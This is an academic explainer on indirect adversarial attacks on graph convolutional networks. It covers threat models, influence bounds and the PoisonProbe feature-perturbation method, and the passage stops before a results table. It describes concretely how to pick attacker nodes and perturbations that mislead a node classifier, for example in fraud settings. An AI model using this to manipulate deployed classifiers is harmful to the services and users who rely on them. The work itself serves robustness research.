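# Indirect adversarial attacks on graph convolutional networks through neighbouring nodes

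## How graph neural networks classify nodes, and what an attacker may change

An indirect adversarial attack on a graph convolutional network changes the class that the network assigns to one node of a graph by altering only other nodes. A graph is a set of objects, called nodes, with links, called edges, between pairs of them. For example, edges can be friendships between people, payments between accounts, or citations between papers. A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as input and computes a representation of each node, which is a list of numbers that the last layer uses to assign a class. Each node's representation depends on the surrounding nodes as well as the node itself, so anyone who controls a nearby node has some influence over the class that node is assigned.

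Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, gave the example of a fraudster who hijacks a few accounts and manipulates them so that the network misclassifies an account he does not control. They regarded it as an open question whether using many nodes makes a prediction more robust than using one, or whether a change to one node can spread through the links and affect many others. Takahashi (2020), in *Indirect Adversarial Attacks via Poisoning Neighbors for Graph Convolutional Networks*, later narrowed the question to a single altered node and asked how many links from the target it could be.

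### Node classification in a citation network

The usual test case is a citation network, where each node is a paper and each link is a citation, treated as undirected. Each paper has a long list of binary features, one for each word in a fixed vocabulary, with a 1 if the word occurs in the paper. Each paper also belongs to one of a few subject classes. The classifier receives the class, or label, of only a small share of the papers and must predict the rest.

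*Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks* (Kipf and Welling, 2016), which introduced the graph convolutional network (GCN), used three datasets that recur throughout this literature. Cora has 2,708 papers in seven classes, with 5,429 links and 1,433 features. CiteSeer has 3,327 papers in six classes, with 4,732 links and 3,703 features. PubMed has 19,717 papers in three classes, with 44,338 links and 500 features. A fourth dataset, Cora-ML, is a different graph from Cora. *GCON* (2024), a paper on privacy-preserving training, lists 2,995 papers and 2,879 features for it, and Zügner and colleagues kept only its largest connected component, which has 2,810 papers. Takahashi's dataset table, however, gives the name Cora-ML to a graph with Cora's 2,708 nodes and 1,433 features.

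Papers tend to cite papers on the same subject. This is an example of homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks* (2020) measures it as the fraction of links that join two nodes of the same class. A value near 1 means strong homophily, and a value near 0 means heterophily, where most links join nodes of different classes. *GCON* uses a similar measure, the share of same-class neighbours at each node averaged over all nodes, and reports 0.81 for Cora-ML, 0.71 for CiteSeer and 0.79 for PubMed. In graphs like these, the words in a paper's neighbours are good evidence of its subject, and a GCN uses them directly.

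### The graph convolutional layer

Kipf and Welling's network consists of layers that all follow one rule:

H⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = σ(Â H⁽ˡ⁾ W⁽ˡ⁾), where Â = D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2)

H⁽ˡ⁾ is a table whose rows are the nodes' representations after l layers, and H⁽⁰⁾ is the feature table X. A is the adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two nodes share a link and a 0 elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix I links each node to itself, so that the layer also uses the node's own features. D̃ is a diagonal matrix of the nodes' degrees, which are their numbers of links, including the self-link. W⁽ˡ⁾ is a matrix of weights learned during training and shared by all nodes, and σ is a non-linear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

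Multiplying by Â replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows. The weight between nodes i and j is 1/√(d̃ᵢ d̃ⱼ), where d̃ᵢ is node i's entry in D̃. Suppose a target paper has two links, so its entry is 3, and one of its neighbours also has two links while the other has eleven. The target's new row is one third of its own row, plus one third of the first neighbour's, plus one sixth of the second's, since 1/√(3 × 12) = 1/6. Training changes W but not these fractions, so a GCN cannot learn to discount one particular neighbour.

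For node classification Kipf and Welling stacked two layers:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W⁽⁰⁾) W⁽¹⁾)

The inner product Â X combines each paper's words with those of the papers it shares a link with. Multiplying by the outer Â combines these results across links again, which brings in words from neighbours' neighbours. Softmax turns each row of final scores into probabilities over the classes. A two-layer GCN therefore classifies a node from everything within two links, or hops, of it. This region is the node's receptive field. Deeper GCNs have larger receptive fields, but Kipf and Welling got their best results on these citation datasets with two or three layers, so most attacks in the literature target a two-layer model.

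On Cora, the two-layer GCN classified 81.5 per cent of test papers correctly, compared with 55.1 per cent for a network that ignored the links and used only each paper's words. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018) reports a similar gap, 79.8 against 55.9 per cent. The gain comes from mixing the features of linked papers, and an attacker who works through neighbours exploits the same mixing.

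The GCN is one member of a wider family. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) showed that at least eight earlier models fit a single scheme, message passing. In each round every node v first collects a message from its direct neighbours,

m(v) = Σ M(h(v), h(w), e(v,w)), summed over the neighbours w of v,

and then computes its new state as U(h(v), m(v)). Here h is a node's current state, e holds any features of the link, and M and U are functions that differ from model to model. In a GCN the message is the neighbour's state scaled by the degree factor, and the update multiplies by W and applies σ. Because each round moves information by one hop, the possibility of indirect attack belongs to the scheme as a whole, though its strength may depend on the choice of M and U.

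*Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard measure of how secure a prediction is, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A negative margin means a wrong classification. If a paper scores 2.1 for its true subject and 1.4 for the runner-up, the margin is 0.7, and an attacker has to lower it by more than 0.7 to cause a misclassification. Some studies compute the margin from raw scores and others from probabilities or their logarithms, which affects its size but not its sign.

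### Why training includes the test nodes

Kipf and Welling trained with 20 labels per class "but all feature vectors". On Cora, that makes 140 labelled papers out of 2,708. Training minimises a loss that measures errors on those 140 papers only, but Â X is computed over the whole graph, including the words and links of every test paper. This is the transductive setting, in which the graph is complete from the start and the task is to fill in its missing labels. With so few labelled papers, leaving the others out would remove most of the labelled papers' neighbours.

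The alternative is the inductive setting, in which the test nodes arrive after training. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* that Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed were built for transductive learning, and that robustness researchers adopted the setting along with the data.

### What an attacker may change

Zügner and colleagues distinguished the target, which is the node whose class the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which are those whose features or links the attacker can alter. These two roles coincide in attacks on image classifiers. In a direct attack, the target is itself the attacker node. In an indirect attack, which they call an influencer attack, the target is not one of the attacker nodes.

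The boundary between direct and indirect attacks is less clear when the attacker changes links. Zügner and colleagues' formal condition allows a change to any link with at least one end at an attacker node, which includes a new link between an attacker node and the target. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a survey by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), counts any change to the target's own links as direct. The reported result of an indirect attack on links therefore depends on whether the attacker could attach links to the target. This ambiguity doesn't arise for attacks that change only the features of other nodes.

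Besides changing features and edges, an attacker may add nodes. In a graph injection attack, the attacker creates new nodes, chooses their features and connects them to existing nodes, leaving the original links unchanged. *PEANUT* (2026) calls this the more practical threat. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) explains that changing existing elements requires permission, and that large-scale changes can easily be detected. On a social network, for example, opening a fake account is easier than altering someone else's. Injection raises the question about links again, because a fake account that befriends the target changes the target's neighbourhood.

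Zügner and colleagues limit the attacker to a budget of Δ changes, counting each flipped feature and each added or removed link as one change. In their main experiments, Δ is the target's degree plus two, because nodes with many links are harder to attack. They also required the changes to be unnoticeable. The altered graph had to pass a strict statistical test comparing its distribution of degrees with the original's, and the attacker could add a word to a paper only if that word commonly occurs alongside words already there. Without the rule about words, their method added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

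Other papers measure the attacker's changes in other units. *Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) limits the number of attacker nodes. Takahashi set no budget in advance. He let each feature of the attacker node take any value between 0 and 1, and his algorithm searched for the smallest successful change, measured by Euclidean distance. Attacks on many targets at once are often limited to a percentage of all links in the graph, but Gosch and colleagues object that this can allow far too many changes. Five per cent of the links in Cora-ML comes to 798 changes, while the average node has 5.68 links, so an attacker could completely rewire many neighbourhoods. Gosch and colleagues therefore add a separate limit for each node.

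The last dimension is the attacker's knowledge. In Jin and colleagues' terms, a white-box attacker knows everything, including the model's weights. A grey-box attacker lacks the weights but has the training data and labels, and can use them to train a surrogate, a stand-in model for computing the attack before applying it to the real one. Zügner and colleagues' surrogate is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU, which reduces to softmax(Â² X W) and is simple enough for them to compute the effect of each candidate change exactly. A black-box attacker has neither weights nor labels but can see the graph and query the model for its outputs. Usage varies, though. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* classes surrogate-based attacks as black-box, while *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the outside attacker as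 having only the model's predictions. "Black-box" may therefore describe an attacker who has the entire graph or one who has little more than the model's predictions.

### Evasion and poisoning

An evasion attack changes the data given to a trained model, while a poisoning attack changes the data before training and so also affects the model's weights. Jin and colleagues express both in one formula. The attacker looks for an altered graph Ĝ on which the model f misclassifies the target, where the weights of f minimise the training loss on a graph G′. The attack is evasion if G′ is the original graph and poisoning if G′ is Ĝ. Poisoning is harder to solve because each candidate change implies a different trained model. Zügner and colleagues avoided this difficulty by computing the changes on the fixed surrogate, then retraining the real model to test whether they still worked.

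The transductive setting blurs the distinction between attacks before and after training. The test papers are in the graph during training, so altering them beforehand also alters the training data, and Zügner and colleagues concluded that evasion with fixed weights is unrealistic here. Gosch and colleagues pointed out a different problem. If the attack comes after training, the defender already has a clean copy of every test node, and a model that simply replaced the altered graph with the stored one would be perfectly robust without losing accuracy. They proved this and then came close to it in practice. On Cora, a flexible GNN trained on an earlier model's predictions for the clean graph memorised them and kept nearly constant accuracy under severe attack. *EvA* (2025) also warns that the transductive setting gives a false sense of robustness. This flaw mainly makes defences look better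 than they are, because an ordinary GCN with fixed weights stores no such copy and recomputes its predictions from whatever graph it receives.

The terminology can also mislead. Takahashi's method, PoisonProbe, is an evasion attack in the usual sense, because it alters a node's features but leaves the trained GCN unchanged. He nevertheless uses "poisoning neighbors" in his title, writes of poisoned nodes throughout, and calls the attacker node a "poisoning node".

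### Attack success rate and misclassification rate

One measure of an attack's success is the misclassification rate, the share of targets that the model gets wrong after the attack at a stated budget. Ngo and colleagues compute it only on targets that the model classified correctly beforehand, so that ordinary errors are not counted as successful attacks. Zügner and colleagues instead report the share of targets still classified correctly, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

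Takahashi calculated the attack success rate differently. For each attempt, he randomly chose a target, an attacker node and a wrong class, and the attempt succeeded only if the target was assigned to that class. The success rate at a threshold θ is the share of attempts for which the algorithm found a successful change smaller than θ. His overall rates apply no threshold, so they include successes that needed very large changes. This raises the rates, while requiring a specific wrong class lowers them because that is harder than causing any error.

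Neither measure means much without the attack's budget. On a citation graph of 169,343 papers, Ngo and colleagues found that the same evasion attack on a GCN misled 36.67 per cent of targets with one link change and 58.67 per cent with five. A budget of five link changes cannot be converted into a Euclidean distance of 5 in one paper's features. Even the unit can be uncertain. Takahashi gives a mean of 44.7 for one of his single-node settings, but with 1,433 features held between 0 and 1, the distance for one node cannot exceed √1433, about 37.9. The number would make sense if the distances were squared.

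The choice of targets matters as well. Zügner and colleagues attacked 40 nodes per run: the ten with the highest margins, the ten with the lowest, and twenty chosen at random. Many later papers copied this method. Ngo and colleagues criticise it for including too few high-degree nodes, which are the hardest to attack. Their own set of 50 targets includes the ten nodes with the most links and the ten with the fewest.

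## Theory: how far and how strongly a change at one node reaches another

### The reach of a network with L layers

If an attacker changes only the features of a node v, and the graph and trained weights stay fixed, the effect spreads by at most one hop per layer. In a network with L layers, the change therefore cannot affect a target more than L hops from v.

Induction on the number of layers shows that after l layers, the state of any node t depends only on the features of nodes within l hops of t. This holds before the first layer, because t's state is then its own features. Suppose it holds after l layers. The next layer computes t's state from the states of t and its direct neighbours, each of which depends only on features within l hops of its own node. Anything within l hops of a neighbour of t is within l + 1 hops of t, so the claim also holds after l + 1 layers. Setting l = L gives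 the result. A change outside t's receptive field therefore has exactly zero influence on t, however large the change is and whatever the message and update functions are.

In *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, Alon and Yahav (2020) use the term under-reaching for the corresponding weakness of shallow networks, which cannot use information from distant nodes even when the task needs it. This limit also guarantees that an attacker cannot alter a prediction by changing information at nodes too far away for the network to use.

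The proof requires that the message along a link depend only on the two nodes it joins, and that each node update itself only from its own state and the messages it receives. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (Navuluru, Das and colleagues, 2026) derives the one-layer version of the bound from these conditions, using an equation that organises more than 200 architectures. Some networks break the conditions, either because every node attends to every other node or because a layer rescales states by an average over the whole graph. In these networks, a change at one node can reach any other node in a single layer.

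The bound also applies only to feature changes. An attacker who can add links can shorten the distance to the target, and removing a link in a GCN can affect the target from one hop further away than a feature change can. For example, in a two-layer GCN on the path t–a–v–u, u's features have no effect on t because u is three hops away. But removing the link between u and v lowers v's degree, which raises v's weight in t's result from 0.136 to 0.167.

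### How retraining removes the limit

In a poisoning attack, a change can also reach the target through the weights, because training minimises the loss on the altered graph. That loss sums, over the labelled nodes only, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to each node's true class. Suppose v is within L hops of a labelled node u, while the target t is far from both. Changing v's features changes u's probabilities under any given weights. This changes the loss as a function of the weights, so its minimum moves. The target's scores change too, because they use the same weight matrices as every other node's. This can happen even if no path connects v to t.

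If no labelled node is within L hops of v, v's features do not enter the loss, so changing them and retraining from the same starting point produces the same weights. An attacker with a distant target therefore needs to change the features of a node within L hops of one of the few labelled papers.

For a small change, calculus gives the size of the effect. At the minimum, the gradient of the loss ℓ with respect to the weights θ is zero. Differentiating this condition with respect to v's features x_v gives

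dθ/dx_v = −K⁻¹ ∂²ℓ/∂θ∂x_v,

where K is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Multiplying this shift by the sensitivity of the target's margin to the weights gives the change in the margin. Node v enters the formula only through the labelled nodes within its reach, which are usually a small part of the total. The formula assumes that training ends at a smooth, isolated minimum. Real training starts from random weights and often stops early, so retraining can move margins somewhat even without an attack.

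Zügner and colleagues note that poisoning may also allow indirect influence in ordinary classifiers, where items are independent. The graph adds indirect influence even when the model's weights are fixed, which is the subject of the rest of this section.

### Influence in the linearised GCN

Within the receptive field, the strength of an attack depends on the graph and the weights. The surrogate of Zügner and colleagues separates the two exactly, because it leaves out the ReLU. With L layers its scores are

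Z = Âᴸ X W, where W = W⁽⁰⁾ W⁽¹⁾ ⋯ W⁽ᴸ⁻¹⁾.

The softmax is omitted here because it does not change which class has the highest score. Written out, the target's score for class c is

Z_tc = Σ_u Σ_i [Âᴸ]_tu X_ui W_ic,

where u runs over all nodes and i over all features. If the attacker changes feature i of node v from 0 to 1, only one term of the sum changes, and the score rises by [Âᴸ]_tv W_ic. The gap between a wrong class c and the current class c_old therefore moves by

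[Âᴸ]_tv (W_ic − W_ic_old).

Changing the feature from 1 to 0 reverses the sign. The first factor depends only on the graph and the positions of t and v, and the second only on the word and the two classes. The most damaging word to add is therefore the same at every attacker node that lacks it. The node's position scales the effect of each change, and the effects of several changes add up.

The graph factor is a sum over all walks of L steps from t to v, where a step may stay at the same node because of the self-links. The product of the link weights along a walk is 1/√(d̃_t d̃_v) divided by the degree of every intermediate node, where degrees again include the self-link. Influence along a walk is therefore divided by the full degree of each intermediate node, but only by the square root of the degree at each end.

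In a two-layer network on the path t–a–v, the nodes have degrees 2, 3 and 2, counting self-links. The only two-step walk from t to v passes through a, so its weight is 1/√(2 × 2) × 1/3 = 1/6, or 0.167. Two walks lead from t to a. One stays at t for a step and then moves to a, and the other moves to a and then stays there. Their combined weight is (1/√6)(1/2 + 1/3) = 0.340. The total weight of the walks from t back to itself is 1/4 + 1/6 = 0.417.

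If the target's margin is 0.6 and each flipped word has a weight difference of 1.5, a flip at v lowers the margin by 0.167 × 1.5 = 0.25, so three flips are needed to make it negative. The table compares this graph with a second one in which a has 98 more neighbours, which brings its degree to 101 including the self-link. The margin and weight difference are the same in both, so any difference in the result comes from the graph.

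| Attacker node | Entry of Â² on the path | Flips needed | Entry of Â² with 98 more neighbours at a | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t (direct attack) | 0.417 | 1 | 0.255 | 2 |
| a (one hop) | 0.340 | 2 | 0.036 | 12 |
| v (two hops) | 0.167 | 3 | 0.005 | 81 |

In the second graph the entry for v is 1/202. Node v is still two hops from t, but its words now pass through a node that averages across a hundred others. If the 98 extra neighbours had attached to v instead, its entry would be 0.024 and 17 flips would be enough. So distance alone doesn't determine the strength of an indirect attack. The figure of 81 flips is also optimistic for the attacker, because it assumes 81 available words that all have a weight difference of 1.5. A real attacker would use the best words first and gain less from each later one.

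The formula is exact for the surrogate but only approximate for an actual GCN, which applies a ReLU to the hidden units at every node after the first layer. The words of v reach t through the hidden units at a, and an inactive unit there blocks whatever would pass through it. A large change can also switch units on or off, and then the effects are no longer additive.

### Influence as a random walk

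The entries of Âᴸ have a simple interpretation in terms of a random walk. At each step, the walker moves from its current node to one of its neighbours or stays where it is, choosing among all these options with equal probability. Let M be the matrix of one-step probabilities, so that [Mᴸ]_tv is the probability that a walker starting at t is at v after L steps. The GCN's entries are these probabilities with a correction for degree:

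[Âᴸ]_tv = √(d̃_t / d̃_v) × [Mᴸ]_tv.

On the path t–a–v, a two-step random walker starting at t ends at t with probability 5/12, at a with probability 5/12 and at v with probability 1/6. If a has 98 more neighbours, the probability of ending at v falls to 1/202, because most walkers at a then move to one of the new neighbours.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks*, connected the random walk to GCNs that keep the ReLU. They define the influence of node y on node x as the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives of x's final representation with respect to y's features. Each node's share of the total influence on x gives x's influence distribution. Their Theorem 1 states that, for a k-layer GCN that takes a plain average over each neighbourhood, the expected influence distribution of x is the distribution of a k-step random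 walk from x.

The proof applies the chain rule to every walk from x to y. Each walk contributes the product of the averaging weights along it, the weight matrices, and zeros and ones that mark which ReLU units are active. Xu and colleagues assume that every path through these units is active with the same probability. The weight matrices and ReLU terms are then the same on average for all nodes, so they cancel when the influences are turned into shares. Only the averaging weights remain, and their products are the random-walk probabilities.

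The assumption about the ReLU is strong, since training determines which units are active and these differ from node to node. The proof also averages signed derivatives, while the definition uses absolute values, so the result is better treated as an approximation. As evidence that it works in practice, Xu and colleagues compared heat maps of influence in two-, four- and six-layer GCNs trained on Cora with maps of the corresponding random walks. The maps look alike, except at some high-degree nodes. Xu and colleagues attribute this exception to the standard GCN's symmetric weights, which give such nodes less influence.

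Adding layers brings more attacker nodes within reach, but in a densely connected part of the graph each of them has a smaller share of the influence. The corresponding random walk spreads almost evenly over the nodes there after a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of their number. In a tree-like part, it stays near its starting point for much longer.

In the linearised GCN, as the number of layers L grows, [Âᴸ]_tv on a connected graph approaches √(d̃_t d̃_v) divided by the sum of all degrees, with self-links included. That sum is 13,566 for Cora, so if the whole graph were connected, the entry for two papers with four links each would approach about 0.0004. In a two-layer network, the entry for two papers two hops apart is 0.04 if there is only one path between them and every paper on it has four links. In a very deep network, changes could reach a node from any distance on Cora,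 but a typical node would have almost no influence.

### Bottlenecks and the Jacobian bound

Separate research into why GNNs learn so little from distant nodes arrived at the same quantities. Alon and Yahav's explanation starts with the growth of the receptive field. If every node has four links and the graph has no cycles, the field contains 17 nodes at two hops and 161 at four, but each node must compress all incoming information into a representation of fixed length. They called the resulting loss of information over-squashing. They demonstrated it with binary trees in which the root's correct label depended on matching the root to one of the leaves. A GCN reached perfect training accuracy on trees up to depth three but only 70 per cent at depth four.

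Topping, Di Giovanni and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature*, made the idea precise using derivatives. The table of derivatives of a network's outputs with respect to its inputs is called its Jacobian. For simplicity they treat each node's state h and feature x as single numbers. Suppose the derivatives of the update function never exceed α in size and those of the message function never exceed β. If v is exactly L hops from t, their Lemma 1 states that

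|∂h_t / ∂x_v| ≤ (αβ)ᴸ [Âᴸ]_tv.

When v is L hops from t, the L-hop bound implies that the state of t before the last layer cannot depend on v, so v can affect t only through messages from t's neighbours that are L − 1 hops from v. Each of these neighbours contributes at most αβ times the weight of its link to t times its own sensitivity to v. Repeating the argument layer by layer shows that t's sensitivity to v is at most (αβ)ᴸ times the total weight of the shortest paths between them, which is [Âᴸ]_tv.

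Unlike the formula for the surrogate, this bound covers a wide class of networks and non-linear functions. It applies at every input, so it limits large changes as well as small ones. If an attacker changes x_v by δ, the target's state changes by at most (αβ)ᴸ [Âᴸ]_tv |δ|. Because this is only an upper limit, it guarantees that the attacker is weak when its value is small, but it cannot show that the attacker is strong.

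Topping and colleagues illustrate the bound with a binary tree, for which they give [Âᴸ]_tv as 1/2 × (1/3)^(L−1). By this formula, influence falls by a factor of three with each further hop. However, their definition of Â includes self-links, which give a node inside a binary tree a degree of four, so the factor per hop should be four, though the decay is exponential in both cases.

Their second result concerns bottlenecks, such as a link that forms a bridge between two parts of a graph. They assign each link a curvature greater than −2. The curvature is low when the link's end nodes have many neighbours but few triangles or four-link cycles connect those neighbourhoods. Theorem 4 states that if the curvature of a link between i and j is at most −2 + δ, for a sufficiently small δ, then more than 1/δ nodes two hops from i are on average only weakly sensitive to i. For example, if both ends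 have 400 links and the link belongs to no triangle or four-link cycle, the curvature is −1.99 and δ is 0.01. The theorem then bounds the average sensitivity of over 100 nodes by 0.32 (αβ)². The corresponding entries of Â² are below 0.002, far smaller than the 0.32 in the bound, so the theorem is more useful for identifying bottlenecks than for measuring an attack.

Researchers disagree about what over-squashing is and how much it matters. *Graph Rewiring in GNNs to Mitigate Over-Squashing and Over-Smoothing* (2024), a survey, defines it as rapid decay of sensitivity with distance. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) argues that it can also occur between nearby nodes, as it does in the example with 98 extra neighbours. *Position* (2026) doubts its practical importance, because experiments that reduced over-squashing did not consistently improve accuracy. This dispute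 over whether tasks need the lost information does not affect the bound on an attacker, who depends on the same derivative either way.

A bottleneck that weakens a useful signal from a distant node therefore also weakens an attack from that node. But a GCN that fails Alon and Yahav's tree test at depth four could still react to a large change four hops away. The test measures whether a network can tell many distant signals apart, while an attacker needs only one signal to move the margin.

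Measures against over-squashing can also help the attacker. Alon and Yahav replaced the last layer of existing networks with one that links all nodes, which cut the error rate on a dataset of molecules by 42 per cent. The new layer also puts every node within reach of every other. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* describes a later version of the Jacobian bound in which widening the network, by using longer representations, can make up for a small graph factor. The extra width also raises the limit on an attacker's influence.

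### Why well-connected nodes are strong sources but hard targets

Âᴸ is symmetric, so in the linearised GCN a flip at a hub changes a neighbour's scores by as much as the same flip at the neighbour changes the hub's. The hub still has the advantage because it affects many more nodes and its own scores combine many more inputs.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020), in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*, analysed the first effect. They add the same small change to the features of a node v and ask how much the loss over all nodes grows. They state in Proposition 1 that, for a GCN that takes plain averages, the expected first-order growth is proportional to Σ_t [Mᴸ]_tv, the sum of column v of the random-walk matrix. Each row of this matrix sums to 1 because every walker ends somewhere, but column sums can differ, and column v has a large sum when walkers from many starting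 points end at v. The result assumes that labels and errors follow the same distribution at every node, and it relies on the same ReLU assumption as Xu and colleagues' theorem.

If the 98 extra neighbours added to the path at node *a* have no other links, the graph is a star with *a* at its centre and 100 outer nodes. For two layers, the column sum is 26.0 for the centre and 0.75 for each outer node, so the same small change does about 35 times as much total damage at the centre as at an outer node.

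The second effect comes from differences between the row sums of Â². Suppose all the papers share a class, and the words of each paper favour that class by the same amount. A target's margin in the linearised GCN is then proportional to its row sum, which is 4.08 for the centre and 0.78 for an outer node. If the outer node's margin is 0.6, the centre's is about 3.1. With the same weight difference of 1.5 per word, the centre can change an outer node's class with 12 flips, while an outer node needs 59 to change the centre's.

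This advantage depends on the neighbours sharing the hub's class. If half of them belong to another class, the two groups' contributions partly cancel, and the hub's margin can be small despite its many links. A high degree therefore makes a node harder to attack mainly in graphs with strong homophily.

A large total effect also does not always cause many misclassifications. Ma and colleagues found that attacking the nodes with the highest column sums raised the loss considerably, but the misclassification rate stopped rising as the changes grew larger. They attribute this to diminishing returns, since several strong nodes often affect the same targets and a target can only be misclassified once. They therefore proposed choosing nodes one at a time and excluding the neighbourhood of each node already chosen. They also barred the attacker from using the highest-degree nodes, reasoning that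 hackers are unlikely to control celebrity accounts.

### The separation principle

Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, asked how an attacker with access to every node should divide a fixed budget among them. In the linearised GCN, changing the features by a matrix ΔX changes the scores by Âᴸ ΔX W. The attacker maximises the spectral norm of this change in scores, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The budget γ limits the sum of the squared feature changes.

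Theorem 1 gives an optimal solution:

ΔX = √γ · s wᵀ.

Here s and w are unit vectors. The vector s has one entry per node, proportional to √d̃, the square root of the node's degree. The vector w has one entry per feature and is the direction in feature space that W amplifies most (its top left singular vector). The table ΔX has rank one, so every node receives the same pattern of feature changes, scaled in proportion to the square root of its degree. The separation in the title is that s depends only on the graph and w only on the weights.

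Mafi and colleagues prove the theorem by expanding ΔX in the eigenvectors of Â, but a shorter argument gives the same result. The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. These are 1 for Âᴸ, at most √γ for ΔX, and √λ₁ for W, so the norm of the product is at most √(γλ₁). The solution above reaches this limit because W stretches w by √λ₁ and multiplying s by Â leaves s unchanged. The second fact holds because, for any node i, the sum of √d̃_j / √(d̃_i d̃_j) over the node itself and its neighbours j has d̃_i terms, each equal to 1/√d̃_i, and so equals √d̃_i. Every power of Â therefore also leaves s unchanged, so the best division among nodes is the same at any depth.

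In the star with 100 outer nodes, the change at the centre is about seven times as large as at each outer node. Because the budget limits the sum of squared changes, the centre uses a third of it. This agrees with the earlier conclusion that hubs are strong sources of disturbance. But the theorem is about maximising the total shift in scores, and a large shift at nodes with large margins may cause few misclassifications.

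For an indirect attack on one target t, Mafi and colleagues give a different solution in Proposition 2. The attacker controls a set of nodes A and wants to raise the score of the runner-up class relative to the true class at t. The best rank-one change ΔX again has two factors. The graph factor is Âᴸ[A,t], the target's column of Âᴸ restricted to the nodes in A, and the weight factor is the difference between the two classes' columns of W. These are the two factors of the influence formula, applied to all nodes and features at once. Nodes more than L hops from t have entries of zero and receive no budget. Because the objective is linear in ΔX, the best solution under this budget has rank one even without the rank restriction.

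On the original path, an attacker who controls nodes a and v should divide the changes between them in the ratio 0.340 to 0.167, which gives node a about 81 per cent of the squared budget. Controlling both nodes increases the effect by only 11 per cent compared with using node a alone. If the budget instead counts flipped words, the attacker has no reason to flip words at node v until no good flips remain at node a, because a flip at node a always has about twice the effect of the same flip at node v.

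In the whole-graph result, a hub warrants a larger change because it affects many nodes. In the single-target result, however, a high degree at the attacker node lowers its entry, as the example with 98 extra neighbours at v showed. The best node for an indirect attack on one target is therefore often a neighbour with few links.

The results cover changes to features only. Altering a link changes Â itself, so the score change is no longer a simple product. Proposition 2 and the weight factor of Theorem 1 require knowledge of the weights, though the graph factors do not. When the attacker controls only some of the nodes, Mafi and colleagues suggest keeping the square-root rule within that set as a heuristic, without a proof that it is optimal.

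Both results also omit the ReLU. Mafi and colleagues claim that the linearised optimum is still an upper limit for the real GCN, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose a single node has no links and one feature, and the network has two hidden units with first-layer weights 1 and −1 and second-layer weights 1 and 1. The combined weight is 1 − 1 = 0, so the linearised network's output does not depend on the feature. With the ReLU, the output is the feature's absolute value, so changing the feature from 0 to 1 changes the output by 1. A valid upper limit would have to multiply the norms of the separate weight matrices, which gives 2 in this case.

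The solution often still works when the ReLU is restored. Mafi and colleagues compared it with three other rank-one changes on ordinary two-layer GCNs, and it caused the most misclassifications on Cora, CiteSeer and Cora-ML at every budget. On PubMed, a change spread evenly over all nodes and features caused slightly more at the largest budget.

The theorem also assumes that the graph is connected and its links are undirected. Mafi and colleagues report a largest eigenvalue of Â between 2.23 and 2.30 for three graphs of web pages, although their proof shows that it is exactly 1 under these assumptions. They may have treated the links as directed, in which case the theorem does not apply to those graphs.

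## Experiments that alter the features of other nodes

In the linearised GCN, the influence formula gives the exact shift in a target's scores when an attacker changes a word at another node. In a real network, how often the target's class changes also depends on the ReLU, the target's margin and the limit on the attacker's changes. Published experiments differ most in that limit, and their success rates range from under 10 to 100 per cent.

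### How PoisonProbe works

Takahashi studied an attacker who controls one node and may change its features by any amount. He ruled out changes to links because some applications, such as sensor networks, have a fixed graph. His method, PoisonProbe, starts with a trained GCN, a target t, an attacker node v and a wrong class c. It searches for new features x′ for v that minimise

‖x′ − x‖₂ + λ g, where g = max(0, max_{i≠c} Z_ti − Z_tc).

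Here x is v's original feature vector, and Z_ti is the target's score for class i. The first term is the Euclidean size of the change. The second is the amount by which the highest-scoring other class exceeds c at the target, and it falls to zero once c has the highest score. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ is too small, the search keeps the change small but never reaches class c, while a very large λ lets the search reach c but does little to limit the size of the change.

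The new features must also stay between 0 and 1. Takahashi adopted a substitution that Carlini and Wagner had used against image classifiers, which writes each feature as

x′ᵢ = ½ (tanh(wᵢ) + 1).

Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, every real number w gives a permitted feature. For example, w = 0 gives 0.5 and w = 2 gives 0.98. PoisonProbe can therefore adjust w by ordinary gradient steps without moving the feature outside the permitted range. However, the original features are all 0 or 1, marking whether a word appears in a paper, so no edit to the paper's text could produce an altered value such as 0.3.

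The search has two nested loops. The inner loop takes up to 1,000 gradient steps at a fixed λ and records the smallest change that puts the target in class c. The outer loop tries nine values of λ by binary search. After a success, it moves λ halfway towards the lower end of the remaining range, and after a failure, halfway towards the upper end.

Takahashi's settings make this search coarse for difficult targets. The first λ is 1, and the range runs from 0 to 10⁹. If the first attempt fails, the second value is about 500 million, and even if every later attempt succeeds, the ninth is still about 3.9 million. PoisonProbe then never tries a moderate λ, and at such high values the size of the change carries almost no weight. The successful changes it finds may therefore be larger than necessary, and the sizes that Takahashi reports for difficult targets are best treated as upper limits on what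 the attacker needed.

### Success at one to four hops

Takahashi trained GCNs with two, three and four layers, using 10 per cent of the nodes for training and another 10 per cent for validation. For each combination of network and distance, he drew 200 random triples of target, wrong class and attacker node. The table gives the share of triples for which PoisonProbe found a successful change of any size.

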